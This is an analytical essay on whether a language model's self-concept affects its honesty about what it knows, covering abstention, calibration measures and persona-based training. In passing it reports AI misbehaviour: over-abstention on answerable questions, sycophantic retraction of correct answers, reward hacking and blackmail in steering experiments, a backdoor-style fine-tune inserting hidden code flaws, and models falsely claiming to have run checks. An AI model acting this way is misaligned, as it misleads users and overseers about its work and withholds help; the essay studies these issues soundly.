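# Whether a language model's self-concept affects its honesty about the limits of its knowledge

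## What a model's self-concept is and how its honesty about knowledge is measured

A language model's self-concept is how it represents and describes what it is, what it is like and what it can do. Some developers of chat assistants now shape it deliberately by writing a description of a stable character and fine-tuning the model to fit it. They expect a model with a settled identity to be more likely to say "I don't know", state realistic confidence and admit mistakes. Others think these habits depend on what the model knows and which answers earned reward in training, and that its self-concept has little effect on them.

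The disagreement is hard to settle partly because "honesty about knowledge" combines what a model knows, how well it can tell what it knows, and what it says about its knowledge. A model can change what it says while the other two stay the same, which will make it look more honest than it is.

### Where a model's statements about itself come from

A large language model is first trained to predict text. In this stage, called pretraining, a neural network adjusts its parameters, or weights, to give high probability to each next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. The resulting network can continue a legal brief or a conversation between two sailors, matching the voice of the text so far. Developers then train it further on conversations in which an assistant answers a user. They usually give it example answers to imitate and reward the answers that people or automatic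 graders prefer. After this training, the model by default writes as one character, the Assistant persona. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes this persona as one of many characters the network learned in pretraining.

When a chat model writes "I am careful with facts", the sentence may echo what people have written about AI systems, the example answers it was trained on, or an instruction in the system prompt, the text a developer places before the conversation. Even the name a model gives itself can depend on the system prompt. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, queried a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o through the programming interface and found it confused about its identity, particularly when they asked which version of Claude, a competitor's model, it was. The models they studied appear to receive instructions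 in their web interfaces that state who they are. Assigning a model a role can also change how it describes itself. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) reports that Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, given a prompt that described a researcher, answered "Who are you?" as a researcher. When the experimenters also pushed the model's internal activity away from the Assistant persona, its replies included a flat denial that it was a language model.

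A model's fluent self-description may contain nothing specific to that model. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) asked models to predict their own behaviour in nine evaluations, such as whether they would cave to pushback or misuse a tool. The predictions correlated with actual behaviour at only 0.04. Showing the models the exact test items raised the correlation to 0.24, but asking them about "capable AI agents in general" did just as well, at 0.28. The models were probably relying on a rough theory of how AI assistants behave. These evaluations did not test factual knowledge, where a model might do better, but the result is a good reason not to treat a self-description as evidence about a model without checking whether a description of AI agents in general predicts its behaviour just as well.

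### Three senses of self-concept

*The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models* (Hao and Ho, 2026) defines a model's self-conception as its representation of what "I" refers to, together with its judgments about whether that thing survives a given change. The paper names five candidates for what "I" refers to: the weights, the single running process, the family of related models, the goal pursued, and the stable preferences. The same event can affect each of these differently. Deleting the only copy of a set of weights destroys a self that consists of the weights, removes part of a self that is a model family, and does not affect a self that is a goal, as long as some system still pursues that goal. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) gives an overlapping list of six candidates, which adds, among others, the model together with the tools and setting around it.

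Specifying a model's persona does not settle what its self-concept refers to. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) contrasts two views that both use the persona to determine what counts as one "mind". On one view, the mind is a stretch of a single conversation in which the persona persists. On the other, it is the same persona across all of the model's conversations.

This has some bearing on honesty, because whether "I don't know" is true depends on what "I" refers to. If a model playing a medieval farmer says it has never heard of a virus, the statement is true of the farmer but false of the network. A model with a search engine may be able to supply a fact that is missing from its weights. Hao and Ho's scenarios concern shutdown, copying and the design of successor models, so they do not test whether a model's sense of what "I" refers to changes how often it admits ignorance.

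**Which traits the model has.** This sense of self-concept covers traits such as warmth, modesty, caution and honesty, and it is the one character training mainly aims at. A model's description of its traits can agree or disagree with its behaviour. The position paper *It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes training that shifts a model's self-descriptions towards its behaviour from training that shifts its behaviour towards its self-descriptions. Developers who hope that an honest character will lead to honest answers are relying on the second kind, since a model that has only learned to call itself modest does not behave any differently.

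The sense of self-concept closest to honesty about knowledge is what the model believes it can do. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to predict whether they would succeed at tasks. Every model was overconfident, though most predicted better than chance which tasks they would pass. Newer and larger models were not generally better at predicting this, with Anthropic's Claude models an exception. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) asked models to choose, before attempting a problem, whether to solve it or delegate it. Models kept more problems than they could solve, and some kept nearly all of them.

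*AwarenessBench* (2026) has the model judge, in a separate turn, whether it could answer a question correctly. This yes-or-no judgment counts as accurate if it matches whether the model gets the question right. The separate turn is meant to keep the reasoning behind the answer from influencing the judgment. A high score does not by itself show self-knowledge, because a model that gets 90% of questions right and always says "yes" would score 90% without any.

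The three senses of self-concept can vary independently. A model may correctly call itself a language model and describe itself as humble, yet predict that it will pass tests it then fails. An experiment that changes one of the three and measures honesty therefore tests only the effect of that one.

### Abstention, and a hundred questions

*Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, defines abstention as refusal to answer a query. Reasons include that the question has no answer, the model is too unsure, or an answer may do harm. Here, abstention means only declining to answer because the model does not know or is too unsure. Refusing a dangerous request also lowers the number of questions answered, but it gives no information about what the model knows.

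Suppose three versions of a model each face 100 factual questions, and each would get 60 right if it had to answer them all. Version A answers every question and states 90% confidence each time. Version B abstains on 30 questions, 25 of which it would have got wrong. Version C also abstains on 30 but picks them at random, so on average it would have got 18 of them right and 12 wrong.

| | Version A | Version B | Version C |
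|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 100 | 70 | 70 |
| Right answers | 60 | 55 | about 42 |
| Wrong answers | 40 | 15 | about 28 |
| Accuracy on questions answered | 60% | 79% | 60% |
| Abstentions that avoided an error | none | 25 of 30 | about 12 of 30 |
| Right answers minus wrong answers | 20 | 40 | about 14 |

Only B can distinguish the questions it can answer from those it can't, although B and C say "I don't know" equally often and might seem equally modest to a reader of their transcripts. C's "I don't know" responses remove 12 errors but also 18 correct answers. If an error harms the user as much as a correct answer helps, C leaves the user worse off than A does.

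Most of the measures in the survey by Wen and colleagues are ratios of such counts. *Coverage* is the share of questions the model answers. *Abstention precision* is the share of the model's abstentions that were warranted, and *abstention recall* is the share of questions warranting abstention on which the model abstained. If an abstention is warranted whenever the answer would have been wrong, B has a precision of 83% and a recall of 63%, while C has 40% and 30%. Coverage alone would not show this difference, because it is 70% for both. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* makes the same observation about delegation, where a model can delegate the right number of problems but choose the wrong ones to keep.

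### Calibration and discrimination

When a model states a probability with each answer, finer measures become possible. *Calibration* is agreement between confidence and accuracy: of the answers given 80% confidence, 80% should be right. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Sort the answers into bins by stated confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps with each bin weighted by its size:

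$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $n$ is the number of answers, $B_m$ is the set of answers in bin $m$, and an ECE of zero is perfect. All of Version A's answers fall in one bin, with 90% confidence and 60% accuracy, so its ECE is 0.30.

The Brier score works answer by answer. With $p_i$ for the stated probability and $o_i$ equal to 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong,

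$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Lower is better, and Version A scores $0.6 \times 0.1^2 + 0.4 \times 0.9^2 = 0.33$.

Version A could reach an ECE of zero simply by stating 60% every time. The user would learn the average error rate but nothing about any particular answer. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) use this example, a constant 0.6 from a model that is right 60% of the time, to separate calibration from *discrimination*, the ability to give higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones. This also happens in practice. In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4, reasoning step by step on school arithmetic problems, was right 93.6% of the time and stated 100% confidence on every problem. Its ECE was 0.064, close to the ideal of zero, but its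 stated confidence didn't help identify the errors.

The standard measure of discrimination is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. The curve plots the share of right answers above a confidence cut-off (the hit rate) against the share of wrong answers above it (the false-alarm rate), as the cut-off moves from the highest confidence to the lowest. The AUROC equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and a score of 1 means every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one.

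Version A has an AUROC of 0.5 whether it states 90% or 60%. If Version B answers all 100 questions, stating 79% confidence on the 70 it answered before and 17% on the other 30, its ECE is about zero, like that of the constant 60%, but its AUROC is 0.77. The Brier score also differs, at 0.24 for the constant 60% and 0.16 for Version B, because it combines miscalibration with resolution, a measure of how far the confidence levels sort answers into more and less accurate groups. It also includes a term for the overall rate of right answers, so a model's Brier score can improve just because the model has learned more facts.

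*Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) gives an example in which the less useful model has the better ECE. One model reports 90% confidence on every question and is right 90% of the time. Another is right 80% of the time, and reports 95% when it is right and 60% when it is wrong. The first model's ECE is 0 and the second's is 0.16, yet only the second model's confidence shows which answers to trust. Rescaling the second model's confidence would fix its calibration without changing how it ranks its answers. No rescaling can rank the first model's answers, because they all have the same confidence.

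Yona and colleagues collected published AUROC values, which measure discrimination, for factual questions and found that most lay between 0.70 and 0.85. They then simulated a well-calibrated model with a 25% error rate and an AUROC of 0.71. To cut its errors to 5% by abstaining, the model had to withhold 52% of its right answers. At an AUROC of 0.85 it still had to withhold about 28%, and the share fell below 5% only at 0.95 or above. On these figures, a developer who wants far fewer errors from a model with ordinary discrimination has to accept many needless refusals, however sincere the model's character is.

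### Acknowledgment of error

Acknowledgment of error also has two sides, which are saying that an earlier answer was wrong when it was and not saying so when it was right. Measuring it therefore requires both the share of wrong answers the model retracts and the share of right answers it retracts. If a user asks Version A "Are you sure?" after each of its 100 answers and it retracts every one, it has acknowledged all 40 of its errors but also disowned 60 correct answers. Judged on its errors alone, it would seem perfectly candid. This behaviour is often sycophancy, a shift towards what the user seems to believe. Pres and colleagues treat sycophancy as a failure of consistency, because the answer changes although nothing relevant to the question has.

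Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) point out in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* that if a model's confidence reflects only the strength of the evidence that selected its answer, the model cannot recognise an error once it has committed to that answer. They found that the confidence Google's Gemma 3 27B reports draws on more than the probabilities of the answer's tokens. The model may well have the means to notice some of its errors, though their experiments concern confidence ratings rather than retractions.

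### The chain from knowledge to words

Several steps lie between a fact stored in a model's weights and a sentence on the screen. First, the model either has the knowledge or lacks it. As it processes the question and forms an answer, its activations (the numbers that pass through the network) carry a signal, called internal confidence, that predicts whether the answer is right. The model then selects whether to answer, hedge or decline, and finally puts that choice into words.

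The best-documented part is the step from internal confidence to decision. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, describe it with a soft threshold:

$$\Pr(\text{abstain}) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{T - C}{\tau}\right)$$

Here $C$ is the model's confidence, $T$ is the confidence it requires before it answers, and $\tau$ sets how sharply it switches between abstaining and answering. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability, and a model whose confidence equals $T$ abstains half the time.

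GPT-4o answered 1,000 multiple-choice factual questions with no option to abstain and got 63.7% right. It was then given the same questions with an option to abstain, and advised that some might have no correct answer and that it was better to be safe. It abstained on 56.6% of the questions and got 69.1% of the rest right. Its behaviour fitted a rule of answering only when its confidence was above about 77%.

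The gain is small given how often GPT-4o declined to answer. Assuming it would otherwise have given the same answers as before, it withheld roughly 63% of its wrong answers and 53% of its right ones, which is much closer to Version C than to Version B. Yet its output probabilities, after a standard correction for calibration, separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.90. GPT-4o seems to have left much of that information unused when deciding whether to answer. It was presumably overcautious in part because it followed a false warning about questions with no correct answer.

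When the experimenters instead told the models to abstain below a given level of confidence, abstention rose with that level, but the confidence measured beforehand still predicted which questions a model would decline. The instruction changed the threshold for abstaining and left the confidence signal largely unchanged. Thresholds also differ widely between models. When free to abstain, the four models in the main analysis declined between 27% and 82% of the questions. The experimenters excluded a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, because it declined only 4%. They leave open whether training objectives explain these differences.

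Barkan and colleagues found a failure at an earlier step, when models estimate their own chances of success. The models they tested made roughly rational decisions given those estimates, but the decisions turned out badly because the estimates were too high. Raising or lowering the decision threshold would have been a crude remedy.

The last step, from decision to words, can fail on its own. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) finds that instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, even though their internal signals still separate right answers from wrong ones. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) follows an extreme case, a model of classical Chinese that had no assistant training. Its internal signal of uncertainty grew stronger throughout pretraining, but it did not express uncertainty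 in its text at any checkpoint. Models apparently have to learn to put doubt into words, and assistants learn this in the same post-training that gives them a character. It is therefore hard to tell afterwards whether an assistant expresses doubt because of its character or because it was trained to express doubt.

Models can also express uncertainty in different ways. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) compares three: hedges such as "might", abstention and numerical scores. According to the paper, earlier studies grouped hedges with scores and treated abstention as a separate issue. Yona and colleagues propose judging all such expressions by whether they match the model's own uncertainty about that particular answer. By this standard, a model makes an honest mistake if it gives a wrong answer with confidence that matches its internal certainty, and only more knowledge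 could have prevented the error.

A self-concept could act on this chain at several points. It can hardly add facts to the weights, although a role may change which answer the model gives. It could affect internal confidence, most plausibly through the model's beliefs about its abilities. If most of the 40 errors in the example concern minor chess tournaments, a model that represents itself as poor at chess history has a reason to abstain on those questions in particular, and could move from Version A towards Version B, whereas a model that represents itself only as fallible has no reason to single them out. Traits like modesty and caution seem more likely to affect the threshold, making the model abstain more often without improving the confidence signal that determines which questions it abstains on. A trait could also affect only the wording, adding "I think" to answers the model would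 have given anyway.

### Why willingness and discrimination need separate measurement

Psychologists faced this problem in perception experiments and addressed it with signal detection theory. The theory splits performance into sensitivity, which is how well the evidence separates two states, and the criterion, which is how much evidence the observer requires before responding. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) explains that changing the rewards shifts a human observer's criterion but not their sensitivity, while degrading the stimulus lowers sensitivity but does not shift the criterion. For a language model that answers questions, discrimination corresponds to sensitivity, and willingness to abstain reflects the criterion.

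Versions A and B may be the same model with different thresholds, since A may have B's internal signal but never act on it. C is a different kind of model, because it abstains at random and no threshold would make its abstentions informed. So if character training takes a model from no abstentions to 30, the count alone doesn't show whether the training produced B or C. If it produced B, the count also doesn't show whether training improved the signal or only got the model to use one it already had.

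An experiment can tell these apart if it first makes the model answer every question, as Kumaran, Daw and colleagues did, because this shows which later abstentions avoided an error. The natural baseline is random abstention at the same rate, which doesn't change accuracy on the answered questions. Measuring internal confidence before and after training would show whether the confidence signal itself has changed. Recording overall accuracy also helps, because a model that knows more may not be better at judging what it knows. Among four small models in Cacioli's *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, the most accurate on a trivia test had the least informative confidence, and the least accurate had the most informative. There were only four models, and the pattern did not appear on a second set of questions, so the result supports little more than caution about inferring one from the other.

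Errors in marking answers right or wrong can also distort the results. An earlier version of that paper ranked the models differently because its automatic scorer often failed to recognise a correct answer inside a longer sentence. Of the answers that human judges marked correct, the scorer missed 53% from one model and 26% from another. When Cacioli corrected the labels, the model whose confidence had appeared most informative fell to third of four. Experiments on identity are especially prone to this kind of error because changing a model's character usually changes its style, and longer answers can make the model appear less knowledgeable than before.

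## Why identity might matter and why it might not

People who expect a model's identity to affect its honesty usually have one of three reasons. The first is that training may select a whole character, and careful characters hedge. The second is that a character with no fear of failing may find it easier to admit doubt. The third is that a model with an accurate picture of what it is may have specific grounds for distrusting some of its answers. Sceptics reply that models guess confidently because they lack knowledge and because scoring rewards guesses, and that a new self-concept changes neither cause. Some also worry that a strong character could make a model defend its mistakes.

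### A careful character

In the persona selection model, Marks and colleagues treat post-training as evidence about who the Assistant is. Pretraining leaves the network with many candidate characters, some helpful, some rude or manipulative. Each training example, made up of a user's message and a reply, raises the probability of the characters who would have given that reply and lowers the probability of the others. In the notation of Bayes' rule,

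$$P(c \mid x, y) \propto P(y \mid x, c)\,P(c)$$

where $c$ is a candidate character, $x$ the message and $y$ the reply. The outcome is still a spread of characters, which the text of a particular conversation narrows further. To predict what an AI assistant will do, Marks and colleagues recommend asking what the Assistant would do, as the network represents it.

If the persona selection model is right, training only on admissions of ignorance would tend to produce a model that declines too much, so developers would also need plain answers to easy questions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a network starts by giving equal weight to a careful expert, a bluffer and a timid clerk. The expert would say "I don't know" to 60% of obscure questions, the bluffer to 5% and the clerk to 95%. After one training example in which the Assistant says "I don't know" to such a question, the clerk's weight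 would be 59%, the expert's 38% and the bluffer's 3%. Suppose the next example shows the Assistant plainly answering an easy question, which the expert and the bluffer would do 95% of the time and the clerk 10% of the time. The expert's weight would then rise to 80%.

Much of the evidence that a model's traits change together comes from training that had bad side effects. After researchers fine-tuned a model to secretly insert security flaws into code, it expressed a wish to harm people. Another model, fine-tuned to use archaic names for birds, answered unrelated questions as if it were the nineteenth century and said there were 38 US states. Training on flawed code did not have this broad effect when the user's message asked for insecure code, presumably because writing it on request suggested an obedient character rather than a malicious one. Training on descriptions of a behavior can also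 change what a model does. A model trained on many paraphrases of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German did respond in German when the prompt told it to be Pangolin, although its training included no examples of Pangolin doing so.

The persona account was proposed after these results, and it could also have explained the opposite result. Most people who write insecure code are careless rather than malicious, so a model that stayed friendly after training on such code would also have fit the account. Predictions made in advance would be stronger evidence.

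Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI came closer to a forward test in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They wrote conversations that call for fifteen good traits, including truthfulness and openness about uncertainty, and used them for 5% of a model's reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards. A comparison model received the same amount of training without them. The model trained with these conversations did better on 44 of 53 other evaluations, and its scores averaged 9.1 percentage points higher across all 53. It was better by a statistically significant margin on 30 evaluations and worse by a significant margin on 3. When the added conversations concerned only health, the model still improved on 17 evaluations outside health.

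So good behaviour can spread from one subject to another. It is less clear that it spreads from one trait to another, as the argument from character requires, because honesty was among the traits rewarded. In one published example, a user asks whether a medical trial the model cited earlier is real, and the scoring guide rewards the model for retracting the claim. We would expect such training to improve honesty whether or not models have characters. A cleaner test would reward fairness and caution but not honesty, and then measure calibration.

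Jagadeesh and colleagues also checked whether OpenAI models that do well on one alignment evaluation do well on others. The average rank correlation was 0.107, reliably above chance but weak. The researchers' own trait scores correlated much more strongly with an internal test of factuality, at 0.85. But the models ranged from o3 to GPT-5.5, and newer models tended to score better on the traits. Two abilities that both improve with each release will correlate even if they are otherwise unrelated.

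Fabrication may be a trait in its own right. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* describes patterns of network activity that control a model's character traits, and Marks and colleagues list a propensity to hallucinate among these traits. Strengthening the pattern for hallucination induces the behaviour, and both prompts and training data can shift the pattern. But the pattern might not be part of a character. It could instead lower the model's confidence threshold for answering, which would also lead to more fabrication.

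Even if training selects a careful character, that character may hedge in the wrong places. Marks and colleagues compare the network to an author and the Assistant to a character in the author's story. If the character says that water boils at 50°C, the author may want the character to be wrong or may believe it too. An author who believes it can't correct the mistake by making the character more careful. Marks and colleagues use this comparison to explain why models fail at tasks like counting the letters in "strawberry". In their explanation, the character is meant to be competent, but the network lacks the ability to make it so.

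A language model that imitates careful people will tend to express doubt where people have doubts, but its own errors lie partly elsewhere. This is a serious problem for calibration. A careful doctor in a novel hedges about a prognosis because doctors are unsure about prognoses, but does not hedge about how many times a letter occurs in a short word, since any adult can count. A model imitating that doctor may miscount the letters and express no doubt. To be better calibrated, it has to connect the character's doubt to its own internal confidence, and choosing a careful character does not guarantee that it will.

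The persona selection model makes an unusual prediction about training a language model to say "I don't know". Suppose a developer wants a model to keep its system prompt confidential. Training it to reply that it doesn't know of any such prompt teaches it to lie, and Marks and colleagues expect this to select a character more willing to lie in general. They recommend training it to reply that it can't disclose the prompt. By the same reasoning, training a model to claim ignorance of facts it knows should make it less honest elsewhere. If only the rewards for answering and abstaining matter, the model should abstain more but be no less honest elsewhere. An experiment could test which prediction is right, provided that the experimenters first established which facts the model knew.

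### Security and the fear of failure

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the character Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, and Anthropic uses it in training. It explicitly says Claude should be calibrated, acknowledging uncertainty or ignorance when relevant and avoiding "conveying beliefs with more or less confidence than it actually has", so that its words match its internal confidence. The same passage also says Claude should base its uncertainty on evidence and sound reasoning. This is more demanding, because a model can report its confidence faithfully and still be badly overconfident.

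Askell and colleagues make their argument about identity later, in a passage on flaws and mistakes. They want Claude to own its mistakes as a mature adult would, but without excessive anxiety or perfectionism. They reason that a person who is anxious about failing often behaves worse than a self-assured one, "because fear distorts judgment". They would rather Claude were settled enough to "make judgment calls, query user intent, express uncertainty, or push back". Elsewhere they say Anthropic encourages a stable identity because it believes "such stability is likely to correlate with positive character traits". They report no measurements to support this belief.

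The analogy with anxious people has some appeal, but it suggests that fear could either lower or raise the rate of abstention, in the terms used for Versions A, B and C. Someone afraid of looking stupid may bluff, and someone afraid of blame may hide an error, but anxious people also apologise for things they got right and qualify everything they say. Askell and colleagues cite no research on how anxiety affects calibration in people, so even the analogy's claims about people rest on common experience.

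The other half requires that something in a model works enough like fear, and there is some evidence for this. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) looked for representations of emotion in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, averaged the network's activations over the stories for each emotion, and subtracted the average over all emotions. Each resulting vector is a direction in the network's activity that represents an emotion, such as "desperate" or "calm". Adding a vector to the activations while the model runs, which is called steering, shows whether the representation affects behaviour.

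Steering the model with these vectors changed which activities it preferred, how often it flattered users, and how often it resorted to blackmail in a test scenario. It also affected reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in a test instead of doing the task. The Decoder reports that the model cheated more when steered towards "desperate" and less when steered towards "calm". Based on this, Anthropic suggests that strengthening representations of calm could reduce hacky code.

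This is the closest evidence from models for the claim that fear distorts judgment, and it makes the claim more plausible than the analogy alone does. Cheating on a coding test resembles bluffing on a factual question in that both produce something that looks like success. But these experiments did not measure abstention or calibration. Sofroniew and colleagues also found that the representations track the emotion relevant at a given point in the text and do not by themselves keep a lasting record of the Assistant's mood. A settled character would therefore have to produce calm anew in each situation, because there seems to be no standing state of calm that training could switch on.

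A model's tone may also be a poor guide to how secure it is. Under strong steering towards desperation, the model sometimes cheated while its written reasoning stayed calm and methodical. Training a model to sound composed might therefore change its tone without making it more secure.

Comparing Claude with other models can't test the argument either, because the constitution sets both a secure sense of identity and calibration as goals. If a model trained on it is better at saying "I don't know" when it should, the direct request for calibration is enough to explain the improvement. To find out whether security contributes anything, a developer would have to train one model on a version of the document without the passages on honesty and mistakes, and another on a version without the passages on identity.

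Related work suggests that such an experiment might find an effect. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) trained models on documents discussing a written specification of their character before the usual fine-tuning on behaviour. Two models with identical fine-tuning could end up with different values, depending on the specification. Anthropic reports that training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories of admirable AIs improved alignment on tests that did not resemble that material. A description of a character can evidently change what a model learns from later examples, but values are quite different from calibration, so the effect may not extend to it.

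### An accurate self-model

A different argument relies on facts about the model, whatever its temperament. Each fact is a reason to doubt a particular kind of answer. A language model's training text ends at a cutoff date, which is a reason to doubt its answer about last month's election result. It usually keeps no record of where it learned something, which is a reason to doubt a page reference. The constitution adds that Claude can lack lasting memory between conversations, and that its reports about its inner workings may be inaccurate. The possible inaccuracy is a reason to doubt its explanation of why it gave some earlier answer.

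This argument promises better discrimination, which the arguments from character and security struggle to offer, because the doubt attaches to particular questions, as it does for the model that represents itself as poor at chess history. A self-model could also help with letter counting, where a careful human character goes wrong. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports that when DeepSeek-V3 was asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The correct answer is 1. The error arises partly because the network receives the word as a few tokens, such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K", rather than as separate letters. A model that represented this about itself would have grounds to spell the word out first or to express doubt.

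False self-models also show how self-concept can affect honesty. Marks and colleagues describe how o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, sometimes claimed to have run code on its own MacBook Pro, and even to have miscopied a number from the screen. A Claude model in charge of a vending machine business told a customer that it would deliver goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer. Marks and colleagues attribute such claims to the many human characters in the pretraining text, from which the network builds the Assistant. A user who reads that the model ran the code will trust the result more than they should. A correct self-model would rule out reports of checks that never took place, but a persona built from careful people might be especially prone to them, because careful people check their work.

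Still, a model can have learned a fact about itself and not use it. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates. The model could presumably have explained, if asked, that language models invent such details. That general fact can affect a particular answer only if something connects the two, and training may or may not have built that connection.

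It is also doubtful how much of this is self-knowledge. The useful facts hold for nearly all language models, and a model could apply them as it would apply facts about any other machine. Blandfort and Pawar found that descriptions of AI agents in general predicted a model's behaviour as well as the model's descriptions of itself did. They studied other behaviours, but the same may be true of honesty about the limits of knowledge. If so, teaching a model facts about language models might work as well as teaching it the same facts about itself. An inaccurate self-model can also make a model too cautious. A model that has a search tool but represents itself as cut off from recent events will decline questions it could have looked up.

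### Why guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues explain confident falsehoods without any reference to character. Part of their explanation concerns pretraining. Imagine a sorting task in which half the statements are true and half are plausible but false. Any language model can attempt it, by accepting the statements to which it gives more than a certain probability. They prove that a pretrained model that sorts badly must also write falsehoods:

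$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\cdot\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here $\text{err}$ is the probability that the model generates a falsehood, and $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is its error rate on the sorting task ("Is-It-Valid"). $|V|$ and $|E|$ are the numbers of valid and false statements. $\delta$ measures how far the model's probabilities depart from the training text at the cut-off used for sorting. Pretraining pushes $\delta$ towards zero, because if it were large, a simple rescaling of the probabilities would fit the text better. For birthdays the middle term is also tiny, since each person has 364 wrong dates. A model that sorts no better than chance is wrong on half the statements, and the formula then implies that nearly everything it writes of that kind is false.

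"Why Language Models Hallucinate" derives a more concrete estimate for facts without any pattern to learn. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The facts that appear once help estimate how many are missing from the text. By an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing, the share of a sample made up of items seen only once approximates the chance that the next item will be new. The full bound subtracts corrections, which total about two percentage points plus $\delta$ for 100 million training examples.

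These results do not make falsehoods inevitable. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program would never hallucinate if it used a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and replied "I don't know" to everything else. Pretraining does not produce such a program because it would fit ordinary text very badly. Later training could move a model closer to this behavior, and the rest of their argument is about why it often fails to.

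They blame scoring. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. If a model's chance of being right is $p$, a guess earns $p$ on average and "I don't know" earns zero, so guessing pays however small $p$ is. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine scored answers simply as right or wrong, and the tenth offered at most partial credit for admitting ignorance. They propose stating a confidence target $t$ in each question and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. The expected score for answering is then

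$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is above zero only when $p$ is greater than $t$. For a target of 75%, a wrong answer costs three points.

The ranking of the three versions of a model from the earlier example depends on the scoring rule. With ordinary scoring, Version A, which answers everything, gets 60 points, and Version B, which abstains on 30 questions it would mostly have got wrong, gets 55, so a developer choosing between them by score would pick A. With a target of 75%, A drops to −60, B gets 10, and Version C, which abstains at random, gets about −42.

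Some evidence about trained models fits this account. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show good calibration after pretraining and worse calibration after reinforcement learning. This counts against the idea that the Assistant persona brings calibration with it, but doesn't settle the matter, because the same training shaped the persona and supplied the rewards. *Omni-Persona* (2026) reports a similar failure in multimodal models answering questions about particular people or characters. On some questions, the person or character was absent and the model should have abstained. Rewarding grounded answers did not teach abstention, and a score combining answering with appropriate abstention fell below its starting level in every model trained this way, by 0.8 to 4.0 points. The paper attributes this to a bias towards answering that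 the rewards created.

If this is right, calibration needs a signal that predicts whether an answer is correct and an incentive to report it. Many models already have such a signal, and rewards can provide the incentive. In the abstention experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, GPT-4o's output probabilities provided the signal. Neither the signal nor the incentive requires a self-concept, and the program with the database has none.

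That program gives good reason to think identity isn't necessary for abstention, but identity could still have an effect. A model trained with the same rewards might report its uncertainty better with one self-concept than with another.

The scoring argument also describes the best strategy for a test-taker, which actual models follow only in part. When Kumaran and colleagues gave models the option to abstain, most used it often, though at very different rates. A model that had learned only to maximise right answers would never abstain, so developers evidently reward other things besides benchmark scores. The argument explains why there is pressure towards guessing across the whole field, but it doesn't explain why models differ so much in how often they abstain.

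Explanations based on rewards and on character may describe the same process. In the persona selection model, each rewarded guess is evidence that the Assistant is the sort of character who guesses. Someone who holds this view can accept Kalai and colleagues' proofs and also expect that bluffing on tests will teach a model to bluff about other things. Askell and colleagues have a similar worry about narrow rules. A model trained always to recommend professional help, even when that doesn't serve the person, might come to represent itself as caring more about protecting itself than about the user. A rule to hedge every answer could plausibly do the same.

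The disagreement is therefore about why honesty transfers from the situations a model was trained on to new ones. This matters because no developer can reward the right degree of doubt in every situation a model will meet. If honesty transfers because the model has learned something about its character, changing its self-concept should change how far honesty spreads. But the change may not matter if the model has instead learned to use its internal confidence, which is available on any subject. Jagadeesh and colleagues found transfer from health to other subjects, which is compatible with either explanation.

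### A character that defends its errors

A strong identity could also make a model less honest about the limits of its knowledge. The constitution calls for "directness and confidence" in Claude's perspectives, and under it Claude does not need outside validation to feel confident in its identity and is free to rebuff attempts to destabilise its sense of self. It doesn't require Claude to stand by false statements. Under the constitution, Claude should also be open to other viewpoints and own its mistakes, and it can change its answers while its values stay fixed.

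Training a model to stand firm when users challenge its identity may also make it stand firm when they correct its facts, because "you're wrong about what you are" and "you're wrong about that date" are similar moves in a conversation. The persona selection model gives this worry some support. If traits tend to occur together, the effect of the training depends on which people in the pretraining text resist being told they are wrong. Some of them are secure and some are merely stubborn, and the network can't learn which kind to imitate from examples of resistance alone. It would also need examples in which the Assistant accepts a good correction.

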